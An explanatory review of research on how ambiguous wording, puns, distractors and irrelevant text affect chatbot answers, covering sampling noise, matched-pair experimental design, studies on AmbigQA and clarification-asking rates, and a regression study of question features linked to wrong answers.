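# Whether ambiguous, pun-laden or distracting text systematically changes chatbot answers

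## Ambiguity, puns, distractors and how their effects are measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate answers using a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of writing. The answer depends on all the text the model receives, which is usually more than the question. A user may paste in a report, open with a joke, continue a long conversation, or use a word with two meanings without noticing. Researchers study the effects of such text by deliberately adding or rewording it and measuring how the answers change.

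Outside the laboratory, chatbots normally have to deal with irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give the example of an AI agent that reads long source files and logs before making one small edit to a program. Most of what it reads is irrelevant to the edit, and a mistake at one step can spread to later steps.

If a chatbot's answer changes after someone adds a pun, it is hard to show that the pun caused the change, because chatbots give varying answers to the same question anyway.

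### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a simplified example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A one-page answer takes several hundred draws, each of which depends on the ones before it, so if two answers differ by one word early on, the rest of their text can differ too.

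A chatbot answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next token. After the text "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker for the answer, "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before answering, and "reasoning effort" is the usual name for how much of this a model does.

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, and the context is everything in the prompt other than the question itself. In most chatbots, the context starts with a hidden "system prompt" of general instructions that the user never typed. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long, according to *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook. The model uses all of these tokens to calculate the next one. It must learn in training to give irrelevant sentences little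 weight, because no separate mechanism removes them. A joke in the context will therefore nearly always shift the probabilities a little, and experiments need to measure whether the shift is ever large enough to matter.

The probabilities are calculated from raw scores called logits, which are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for the four words in the example above. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Before this step, the software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures make the top token more likely to be drawn. The probability of "all" is 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top token.

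In practice, the same prompt can get different answers even at temperature 0, which should in theory prevent this and which experimenters often choose for that reason. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses varied because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it is handling at once. When Horace He rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical, but generation was slower.

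### Kinds of ambiguity, wordplay and clutter

Text is ambiguous when it has two or more readings that would call for different answers. The ambiguity can come from a single word. "How big is a cell?" has one answer in biology and another in prison design, because "cell" is polysemous, meaning that it has several meanings. Ambiguity can also come from grammar, which linguists call structural ambiguity. In "How many old men and women live here?", "old" may or may not apply to the women, and the count depends on which is meant. A question can also be ambiguous because it is underspecified, meaning that it lacks a needed detail such as a date or a place. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is an example, because a reader would need to know which championship, and probably which year.

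Researchers disagree about what "ambiguous" and "underspecified" mean, so two papers that both report results on "ambiguous" questions may have tested quite different things. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user means, and underspecified if the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are missing, as when a doctor lacks a test result. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* counts words with two senses as a type of underspecification, while *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) counts missing details as a type of ambiguity. The last usage is the most convenient for comparing experiments because it makes underspecified questions one kind of ambiguous question.

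A pun is deliberate ambiguity in which the reader is meant to notice both meanings. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) break a pun down into a pun word, an alternative word, and a sense for each. In "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me", both words are "hit", with the senses of striking someone and dawning on them. This is a homographic pun because the two words share a spelling. "I bought a boat because it was for sail" relies on sound, with the reader supplying "sale", and Zangari and Marcuzzo call this type heterographic. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) splits this type into heterographic puns, such as the "missing peace" (piece) of a puzzle, and homophonic puns, such as a dentist's hard day at the "orifice" (office), but notes that some studies merge the categories.

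A text-based language model receives words as tokens, without sound, so it can learn that "sail" and "sale" sound alike only from information about pronunciation in its training text.

A pun placed before an unrelated question is irrelevant context, meaning that it contains no information about the right answer. A distractor is a more misleading kind of irrelevant context because it seems relevant to the answer. Suppose the question is how long a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. "My uncle collects stamps" is merely irrelevant, while "The previous train took 95 minutes" is a distractor because it is about a train and gives a duration close to the correct 85 minutes.

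Experimenters often build nonsense text from pseudo-words, random strings of letters such as "brolk" or "qivest" that look like words but mean nothing. Nonsense text is useful because it has no content, so nobody can say it contained a hint, whereas people do dispute whether some of the clauses researchers have added to arithmetic problems are irrelevant.

### The matched-pair test

In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model each question with and without the added text, keep everything else fixed, and compare the two results for each question. A flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

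Using the same questions on both sides does a good deal of work. Questions differ in difficulty, and if the prompts with puns happened to contain the harder ones, the puns would take the blame. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out the gain in precision. Write A and B for the scores under the two conditions. The variance of the difference, a measure of how far chance spreads it, is

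Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the last term, the covariance, grows as the two conditions agree more about which questions are hard. If the scores vary equally under both conditions and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with no correlation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows what this means for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired test can tell them apart. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each brings that down to between 2 and 4 points. Miller and Wang mostly had comparisons between two models in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for one model with two prompts, and the gain should if anything be larger, since a model with an extra sentence in its prompt is about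 as similar to the original as a comparison can get.

A difference between the two conditions still does not show that the pun caused it, because adding a pun also makes the prompt longer. Another condition with neutral filler of equal length can control for this. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) included one in a study of misleading text shown to models that answer questions about pictures. When bland paragraphs replaced the misleading ones, GPT-4o and the smaller QwenVL-2.5-7B stayed close to 100% correct through every round, while a single persuasive paragraph produced a much larger drop. Length was therefore not the main cause of that drop. However, the models had all started at 100%, so the experiment could detect only losses in accuracy, and length may well matter more on questions that are hard for a model.

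"Equal length" also needs a definition. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's own earlier replies with neutral filler, repeated until it had exactly as many space-separated words as the original. But models process tokens, and unusual words break into more of them, so two passages with equal word counts can have different token counts. For puns, the best filler is probably the same sentence with its second meaning removed, which keeps the topic and tone the same as well as the length.

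Researchers also have to check that altering a question has not changed its correct answer. An added sentence can change the question's meaning or make it unanswerable, in which case a different answer from the model is not an error. This is a particular risk with ambiguous wording, where an answer marked wrong may be correct under the other reading. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of small changes to prompts, used a language model to judge 100 altered items for each combination of test and type of change. For typing errors and deleted, merged or split words, which seemed most likely to cause this problem, three expert annotators also labelled 35 items per combination.

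### What chance does to a small sample

Repetition is the control that experimenters most easily neglect. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. A researcher asks it ten times without a pun and ten times with one, and the pun has no effect. Each batch behaves like ten coin tosses. The two batches will contain equal numbers of right answers about 18% of the time and differ by exactly one about 32% of the time. In the remaining 50% of cases, chance alone makes them differ by two or more, which looks like a change of at least 20 percentage points.

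Testing more questions makes the problem worse if the researcher picks out the ones with the largest changes. Among 100 questions of this kind, about six will lose four or more right answers out of ten by chance, and about six will gain as many. A table of only the six that lost would appear to show an effect, even though chance alone produced it. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by collecting repeated answers without any added text, estimating from them how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracting it.

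Collecting more answers reduces the difference between two batches that is due to chance, but halving it takes four times as many answers. For a question with even odds, the typical chance difference (the standard deviation) is about 22 percentage points with ten answers in each batch and about 7 with a hundred.

Wang separates two sources of noise here. Prediction noise comes from the model's varying answers to one question, and data noise from the particular questions that happened to be in the test:

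total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Asking the same question repeatedly reduces only the prediction noise. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. A researcher therefore needs many questions to test whether puns lower scores in general, and many answers to the same question to test whether a pun lowers the score on that question. Ten puns attached to one question don't count as ten questions, because their results tend to move together. Miller found that ignoring such grouping made the error bars on one reading test three times too small.

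A simple safeguard is to run the whole comparison with nothing added on either side. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a "null test" on two samples from the same model, where any difference has to be noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, reports that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two rival models. This matters for older findings too. Cohen, in *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*, describes an experiment by Abel Salinas and Fred Morstatter in which a single space at the start or end of a prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers (nearly 5%), and greetings and thanks had similar effects. To judge the effect of the space, we also need to know how many answers change when the same prompts are rerun without it.

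Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut. Suppose a model gets a question with a one-token answer right 52% of the time. At temperature 0, it always picks the likelier token and scores 100%. If an added word lowers the probability of the right answer from 52% to 48%, the score drops to zero, so a 4-point change in the model's probability becomes a 100-point change in its score.

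In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o each question from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 100 times with each prompt wording. Changing "Please answer the following question" to "I order you to answer the following question" moved scores on individual questions by as much as 60 points, in both directions, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. With 100 answers per wording, luck does not produce 60-point gaps. However, the tests ran at temperature 0, so the rounding that Miller describes may account for part of the gaps, and the underlying probabilities may have moved much less.

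### Three meanings of "systematic"

People who say puns or clutter "systematically" change a chatbot's answers may mean several different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A "systematic" change may mean an average shift, where scores over many questions move in one direction. If a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 75% when a joke came before each question, and a paired test showed that the drop was unlikely to be chance, the effect would be systematic in this sense, even if nobody could say which questions were affected.

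"Systematic" may mean repeatable, so that accuracy on a given question changes in the same direction each time the test is run. This can happen without a change in average accuracy, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The politeness result is an example, as is much of what Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 with nonsense text, where average accuracy usually stayed about the same while accuracy on some individual questions changed a lot. Sending the identical prompt again is an easier test of repeatability than swapping in different irrelevant text, where the changes recur only partly. Across several types of irrelevant text, the question-by-question changes for OpenAI's gpt-5.4 on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

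The most demanding sense is a predictable change, where someone can tell beforehand from the question and the added text which way the answer will move, using a rule that also holds for models other than the one that suggested it. Neither of the results just mentioned meets this standard. Meincke and colleagues concluded that it is hard to know in advance whether a prompting method will help or harm on a particular question. Zhang and colleagues compared the question-by-question changes between models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so knowing which questions nonsense text affected in one model did not help predict which it would affect in another.

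A distractor gives an experimenter more to base a prediction on than nonsense, which gives little. If the sentence about the previous train does any harm, the wrong answers should cluster at 95 minutes. An experimenter can record this prediction before running the test and then check it on several models.

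## Ambiguous sentences and questions

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A chatbot can pick a film without comment, give both names, or ask which film the user means. The example comes from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*

An experimenter can delete a pun or a distractor and rerun the test, but removing ambiguity from a question means rewording it. The new wording may make the question harder or easier for other reasons.

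### Accuracy on ambiguous questions

Many experiments in this area use AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020. They took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and found that more than half had several plausible answers. For each reading of an ambiguous question, they wrote a more specific question and its answer.

Few of these questions are ambiguous because of an ordinary word like "cell". Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted a sample by hand in *Clarify When Necessary*. In 48%, a word or name could refer to several things, as with *Friday Night Lights*, the title of a film, a book and a television series. Another 44% had more than one valid answer ("When did west germany win the world cup?"). In the remaining 8%, the literal question differed from what the user probably wanted to know.

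*Knowing but Not Showing* (Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie, May 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 randomly chosen AmbigQA questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. The strongest models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much weaker than the models in use by the end of that year. The paper measured whether each model answered correctly, could tell that a question was ambiguous when asked, and ever asked the user for clarification. It ran the tests both with and without Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

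Without passages, GPT-4.1 answered 68.7% of the unambiguous questions correctly and 53.2% of the ambiguous ones. Across the ten models, the averages were 54% and 46%, although Qwen2.5-14B scored four points higher on the ambiguous questions.

This gap is poor evidence that ambiguity changes answers, because the two groups contain different questions. Comparing the ambiguous questions with their specific rewrites is a better test. Su and Cardie had 2,460 rewrites, about 4.3 for each ambiguous question. GPT-4.1 got 55.0% of them right, barely more than its 53.2% on the originals, and the ten models averaged 43% on the rewrites, three points lower than on the originals. If ambiguity were the main obstacle, removing it should have brought the scores much closer to those for unambiguous questions. It seems more likely that ambiguous questions tend to be about things the models know less well,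 such as remakes and minor characters. This test is imperfect, though, because the rewrites include obscure readings that few users would have in mind, and a question with ten readings counts ten times in the average.

Strict marking may also explain part of the gap. On a more lenient score, GPT-4.1 reaches 63.5% on the ambiguous questions and the ten models average 56%, slightly above their average on the unambiguous ones. In one place, the paper describes this score as accepting the answer to any reading of the question. If so, most of the gap came from marking valid answers wrong. Elsewhere, the paper describes it as the share of ambiguous questions for which a model answered at least one rewrite correctly, which would be a different and easier test.

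Zhang and Choi came closer to a matched comparison. They fixed one intended reading for each question, usually the one behind the original Natural Questions answer, and tested models with and without a short exchange that revealed it. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8% for GPT-3 and from 40.0% to 50.9% for the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Because the question and the right answer were the same in both conditions, the gain of about ten points is a fair estimate of how much accuracy these old models lost by not knowing which reading the user intended, though some of it may have come from the extra detail helping the model recall the fact. When every reading counted equally, including rare ones, GPT-3 gained 18 points, from 22.7% to 40.8%. This larger gain would be expected if models usually guess the common reading.

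The same paper ran this comparison on AmbiEnt, an earlier landmark dataset that Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023). Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the right label for "The cake was so dry, it was like eating sand" and "The cake was so dry, it was inedible" depends on whether "inedible" means unpleasant to eat or unsafe to eat. With all readings weighted equally, a clarifying exchange raised Llama 2 13B's score from 28.0% to 49.1%, but GPT-3 stayed at about 31%, roughly what random guessing among three labels would achieve. Rewriting the sentences to remove the ambiguity didn't help either model, so the form in which a model gets the missing information can matter as much as the information itself.

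### Recognising ambiguity when asked

Su and Cardie also asked the models whether each question was ambiguous. Most answered yes for 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, which is the "knowing" in the paper's title, but they also answered yes for many questions that AmbigQA labels as clear. The table gives both rates for six of the ten models, along with how often each model responded with a request for clarification when given the question without being asked about ambiguity. All figures are percentages from the runs without passages.

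| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
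| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

A model that randomly called 70% of all questions ambiguous would score 70% on the ambiguous ones, and Qwen2.5-14B did hardly better than that. The difference between the first two columns shows how well a model can tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. It is largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, at about 24 points, so even these models did only modestly well.

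Two features of the test may have made the models look worse than they were. The prompt defined ambiguity broadly enough to include any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which encourages models to call questions ambiguous. Some questions labelled clear may also be ambiguous. Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's lists of readings were often incomplete or wrong, and built a corrected set of 100 questions for their own tests.

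Models do no better in Chinese. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on short, structurally ambiguous sentences, such as one containing a phrase that can mean either "small pet store" or "store for small pets". When the models had to reply with a single word, most performed at about chance, and many favoured one reply regardless of the sentence. Letting them reason first made their replies more balanced, but the task remained difficult.

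Qwen3-32B's written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. Sometimes it missed the second reading, and sometimes it objected to something harmless, such as "scientific evidence" being a broad concept. In other cases it found both readings but dismissed one. Given a phrase that can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", it described both meanings correctly, decided that the first was more natural, and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous.

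### Answering without asking

The ten models Su and Cardie tested nearly always answered when given only the questions. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, classified the responses. Seven of the ten gave some answer to more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 85.7%, for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it asked slightly more often on the clear ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked clearly more often on ambiguous questions (2.3%) than on clear ones (0.2%). No OpenAI model asked for clarification as much as 1% of the time.

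The judge's sorting was not entirely reliable. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, so it should have labelled about 99% as containing only an answer. It gave that label to 91.7%. Even if all the inconsistent cases contained a clarifying question that the judge missed, GPT-4.1 would have asked one only about 8% of the time.

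Su and Cardie attribute this to training, in which human raters reward responses that look helpful and models learn that answering is rewarded more than asking a question. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the setup could also explain the result. In this part of the study, the models were told to answer the question directly, so some of what looks like concealment may come from following that instruction. The judge also had no category for a response that covers several readings. It would count "Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016" as a plain answer, though that serves the user at least as well as a question would.

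Another objection, from Tang and colleagues, is that a model may be able to give only one of the answers. They distinguish world ambiguity, the number of right answers to a question, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can give once someone spells out the reading. They argue that a model should abstain if it has no valid answer and give the answer if it has one, and that it has reason to ask for clarification only if it has two or more. They tested four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. The larger models could give more of the right answers, but even the best fell well short of the full list. Some of the silence that Su and Cardie observed is therefore probably due to missing knowledge. But some of it may not be, since a model could have learned that an older *Jungle Book* film exists but not who was in it, and still usefully ask which film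 the user meant. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such cases.

Su and Cardie compared answers to the same questions with and without the Wikipedia passages, the only comparison in their study that changes just the context. Adding the passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models also asked even fewer clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, or from about 13 questions to about 2 in a sample of 575.

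Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the mere presence of passages as a sign that a question is answerable. GPT-4o's judgements partly fit this. With passages, it called 62.4% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80.3% without them. But the share of clear questions it wrongly called ambiguous fell further, from 61.9% to 35.8%, so with passages it was both more inclined to call a question clear and better at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones.

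### Which reading a model chooses

A model that answers without asking has to settle on a reading, and it may settle on a different one each time. Semantic entropy, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, captures how far its answers spread over different meanings. The experimenter collects several answers to the same question, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and calculates

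H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose that eight of ten answers name Sterling Holloway, in whatever wording, and two name Scarlett Johansson. Then

H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An even split of five and five gives 0.69 nats, the maximum for two groups, and ten answers with the same meaning give 0. As with accuracy, ten answers are too few for a precise estimate.

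A model may also give scattered, high-entropy replies to a clear question because it doesn't know the answer. Zhang and Choi point out that a clarifying question helps only when the doubt is about the user's meaning. In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026) list four sources of varying responses: underspecified prompts, the quality of the model, tasks that allow varied responses, and different wordings of the same thing. They prove, within a mathematical model of prompting, that uncertainty falls as the prompt contains more information relevant to the task.

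The Chinese ambiguity study used semantic entropy, a measure of how much meaning varies across repeated outputs, to look for effects that yes-or-no questions might miss. Each ambiguous sentence had an unambiguous partner with similar wording. Eleven Qwen models each produced 50 English translations of every sentence, and another model grouped the translations by meaning. All eleven had higher average entropy on the ambiguous sentences, so ambiguity changed their output in a consistent direction. The effect also appeared in a second set of sentences.

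The effect was small compared with the variation already present. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to continue text, averaged 1.61 nats on ambiguous sentences and 1.31 on unambiguous ones. The instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests as a chatbot does, averaged 0.44 and 0.38.

The study says instruction tuning suppresses the uncertainty an ambiguous sentence should produce, but its results don't clearly show that tuned models are proportionally less sensitive to ambiguity. The entropy gap between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences did shrink, here from 0.30 nats to 0.06, but tuning made outputs much less varied on all sentences. Relative to each model's entropy on unambiguous sentences, ambiguity added 19–24% in the base models and 16–39% in the tuned ones.

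For chatbot users, though, the absolute figure is what matters, because they can't tell that a phrase has a second reading if the chatbot never gives it. One of the test phrases, 保护主人的猫, can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen3-8B gave the first meaning in 36% of its translations and the second in 46%. The tuned version gave the first meaning all 50 times, while the tuned version of the larger Qwen3-14B gave the second all 50 times, so asking either tuned model again would not have revealed the other meaning.

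Some of these choices follow common usage. For a phrase that can mean either "it protects the weak" or "it's the weak that protect it", all eight models in the study's examples chose the first meaning in at least 92% of translations and never chose the second. Chinese speakers write about protecting the weak far more often than about the weak protecting others. This tendency to choose the dominant reading is the nearest thing in these experiments to a rule that predicts a model's answer.

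The rule is of little use when neither reading dominates. One phrase of the same form describes an old man who may be giving or receiving help. The tuned Qwen3-8B always had him giving it, while the tuned Qwen2.5-14B always had him receiving it. Tuning can also reverse a model's preference. The base Qwen3-14B translated another phrase as "all sealed" packages 70% of the time and "fully enclosed" 24% of the time, but after tuning it chose "fully enclosed" 96% of the time.

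All this evidence comes from one family of models and from phrases that average about seven characters, with no context that might clarify their meaning. The base and tuned models received slightly different prompts. Translation can also hide ambiguity, because an unclear "he" in Chinese often becomes an equally unclear "he" in English, so the translations all agree.

### Whether newer models ask more often

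Tests on newer models from the autumn of 2026 found that the models asked for clarification more often, but still rarely. The tests involved agents, which search, run programs and use other tools over many steps, so the figures are not directly comparable with Su and Cardie's.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. To find out what people leave out, they collected three junior researchers' searches over two weeks and compared each researcher's first wording with the last. The first version often lacked the scope of the question (45% of cases), a technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets and ran each question with and without those details.

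When all three kinds of detail were missing, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13–18% of runs, depending on the test set, and showed no sign of noticing the gap in 55–74%. When only the scope was missing, it asked in less than 2% of runs. The other two agents, both smaller, almost never asked.

The answers changed a good deal. On one test set, GPT-5.4's score for covering the original question fell from 0.61 to 0.22. One question asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, the report of another agent, DR Tulu, shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. The scores measure agreement with a question that the agent never saw, so a low score does not mean that the report was false. Although the reports covered a somewhat different subject,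 the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly.

Agents that noticed the gap stated an assumption and carried on more often than they asked about it. In three of the four conditions, the runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than the runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a question is very vague, so the comparison does not show that stating an assumption lowers quality.

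*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 computer tasks such as setting file permissions. Each task came in a complete version and six versions with something ambiguous or missing. The agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs where the goal was missing, but in only 13.2% where it was ambiguous and they had something plausible to go ahead with. Where the task left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files, they asked in 4.9% of runs and broke the reference restrictions in 95%. This result shows that clarifying questions offer little protection against this kind of omission, though an agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule it wasn't given.

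How often a model asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the surrounding software that assembles the prompt and carries out the model's actions. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The average rate varied about half as much between models as between harnesses, and nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw.

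### The case against asking too often

Developers do not want their chatbots to ask about every ambiguity. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude tell it to address a query, "even if ambiguous", before asking for more information. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, calls for clarifying questions "as appropriate" when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. Its example of a mistake is an assistant that deletes every file after a request to "clean up my desktop". Answering first would not by itself explain the low rates in *Knowing but Not Showing*, because its judge also counted questions that followed an answer.

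Zhang and Choi argue that many ambiguous requests have one reading that nearly everyone intends. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston in Georgia, but a chatbot that stopped to check would be tiresome. Whether a chatbot should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and how much of a hurry the user is in. Zhang and Choi therefore judge a system by how much its accuracy improves when it may ask about only a fixed share of requests, so a system scores higher if it asks where clarification helps most.

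*CLARA* (2026) describes a system that handles questions about cancer-genomics data and asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous. In a stress test, it caught every question whose result depended on how it was read, but it also asked for clarification on 13 queries where the reading made no difference. A rival system based on machine learning asked far less often but missed one question whose result did depend on the reading. For a researcher exploring data, an extra clarifying question may be better than an unannounced change in which patients are in the denominator. In a busy service, users may start to ignore the clarifying questions.

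Asking too many clarifying questions can also hinder the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) tested agents on airline and retail customer service. Allowing a moderate number of questions raised the success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more was counterproductive.

Telling a model to ask for clarification when necessary does not seem to be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given this instruction either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing detail. When Tang and colleagues put their own rule for when to answer, ask or abstain into the prompt, the models' choices hardly improved, even though GPT-5.5 was fairly good at listing the possible answers when asked.

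Training looks more promising. Li and colleagues reward a model according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, so a vague question gets little reward. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to ask questions about software tasks. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The training took into account whether a missing detail affected the outcome and whether a user could realistically supply it, since a question the user cannot answer takes time without resolving the ambiguity.

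## Which features of a question's wording go with wrong answers

Researchers can also study ambiguity if they group unaltered questions by their wording and see what the wrongly answered ones have in common. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes a Good Query?* with 369,837 questions from 13 existing test sets, which they put to an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They recorded words with several meanings separately from missing details, so the two can be compared.

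### Sorting the questions

Watson and colleagues had GPT-4o itself label each question for 17 yes-or-no features. The prompt gave a three-point definition and five worked examples for each feature, and the model gave a short reason for each label. A question has "polysemous words" if an important word has several distinct senses, the surrounding text doesn't show which one is meant, and the choice would change the answer. "Describe the function of a cell" qualifies, but "How do I open a new account at the bank?" does not. "Lack of specificity" covers questions that omit a time, place or subject, or that have several plausible readings, such as "Tell me about Tesla". Ordinary software added numerical measures such as the number of clauses.

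Because GPT-4o may have seen the published questions in training, Watson and colleagues had it write six paraphrases of each question and answer those instead of the original. Each answer scored 0.6 if a language model judged that it matched the reference answer, plus up to 0.3 and 0.1 for two measures of shared wording. Answers scoring below 0.5 counted as wrong. The judge's verdict therefore decided every case, because an accepted answer scored at least 0.6 and a rejected one at most 0.4. (The paper prints the rule with high scores counting as errors, which must be a slip.) A question with no wrong answers was "safe", one with one to three was "borderline", and one with four or more was "risky".

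The share of risky questions varied with the form of the test, from 8% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer to 23% for multiple-choice questions and 45% for open questions without a passage.

### From odds ratios to probabilities

Safe, borderline and risky have an order but no fixed distance between them. Ordinal logistic regression is a method for outcomes of this kind, and it estimates how strongly each feature goes with a worse category when the other features stay the same. If P is the probability that a question is risky, the model is

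log(P / (1 − P)) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … − c,

where each x is 1 if the question has a feature and 0 if it does not, each b is that feature's coefficient, and c is a cutoff. A second equation, with a lower cutoff but the same coefficients, gives the probability that a question is at least borderline. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. For lack of specificity the coefficient is 0.868, and e to that power is 2.38.

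An odds ratio of 2.38 multiplies the odds of a bad result by 2.38, not the probability. If 20% of questions without a feature are risky, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 0.595, which is a probability of 0.595 / 1.595, or about 37%. The odds ratio for polysemous words, 1.10, would give about 22%.

| Feature | Odds ratio | A 20% risk becomes | Difference between matched questions |
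|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 37% | +20 to +21 points |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | 31% | +8 to +10 points |
| Negation | 1.36 | 25% | not usable |
| Excessive details | 1.28 | 24% | not usable |
| Unclear "it", "he" or "that" | 1.24 | 24% | +6 to +7 points |
| Polysemous words | 1.10 | 22% | +1.4 to +1.6 points |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 22% | +0.9 to +1.5 points |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 8% | not usable |

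Risk here means the chance that GPT-4o gets at least four of a question's six paraphrases wrong. For open questions without a passage, where the risk is about 45%, a polysemous word would raise it to 47% and a lack of specificity to 66%. With so many questions, even an odds ratio of 1.10 is highly statistically significant, so significance doesn't show which features matter.

### Problems with the labels and the marking

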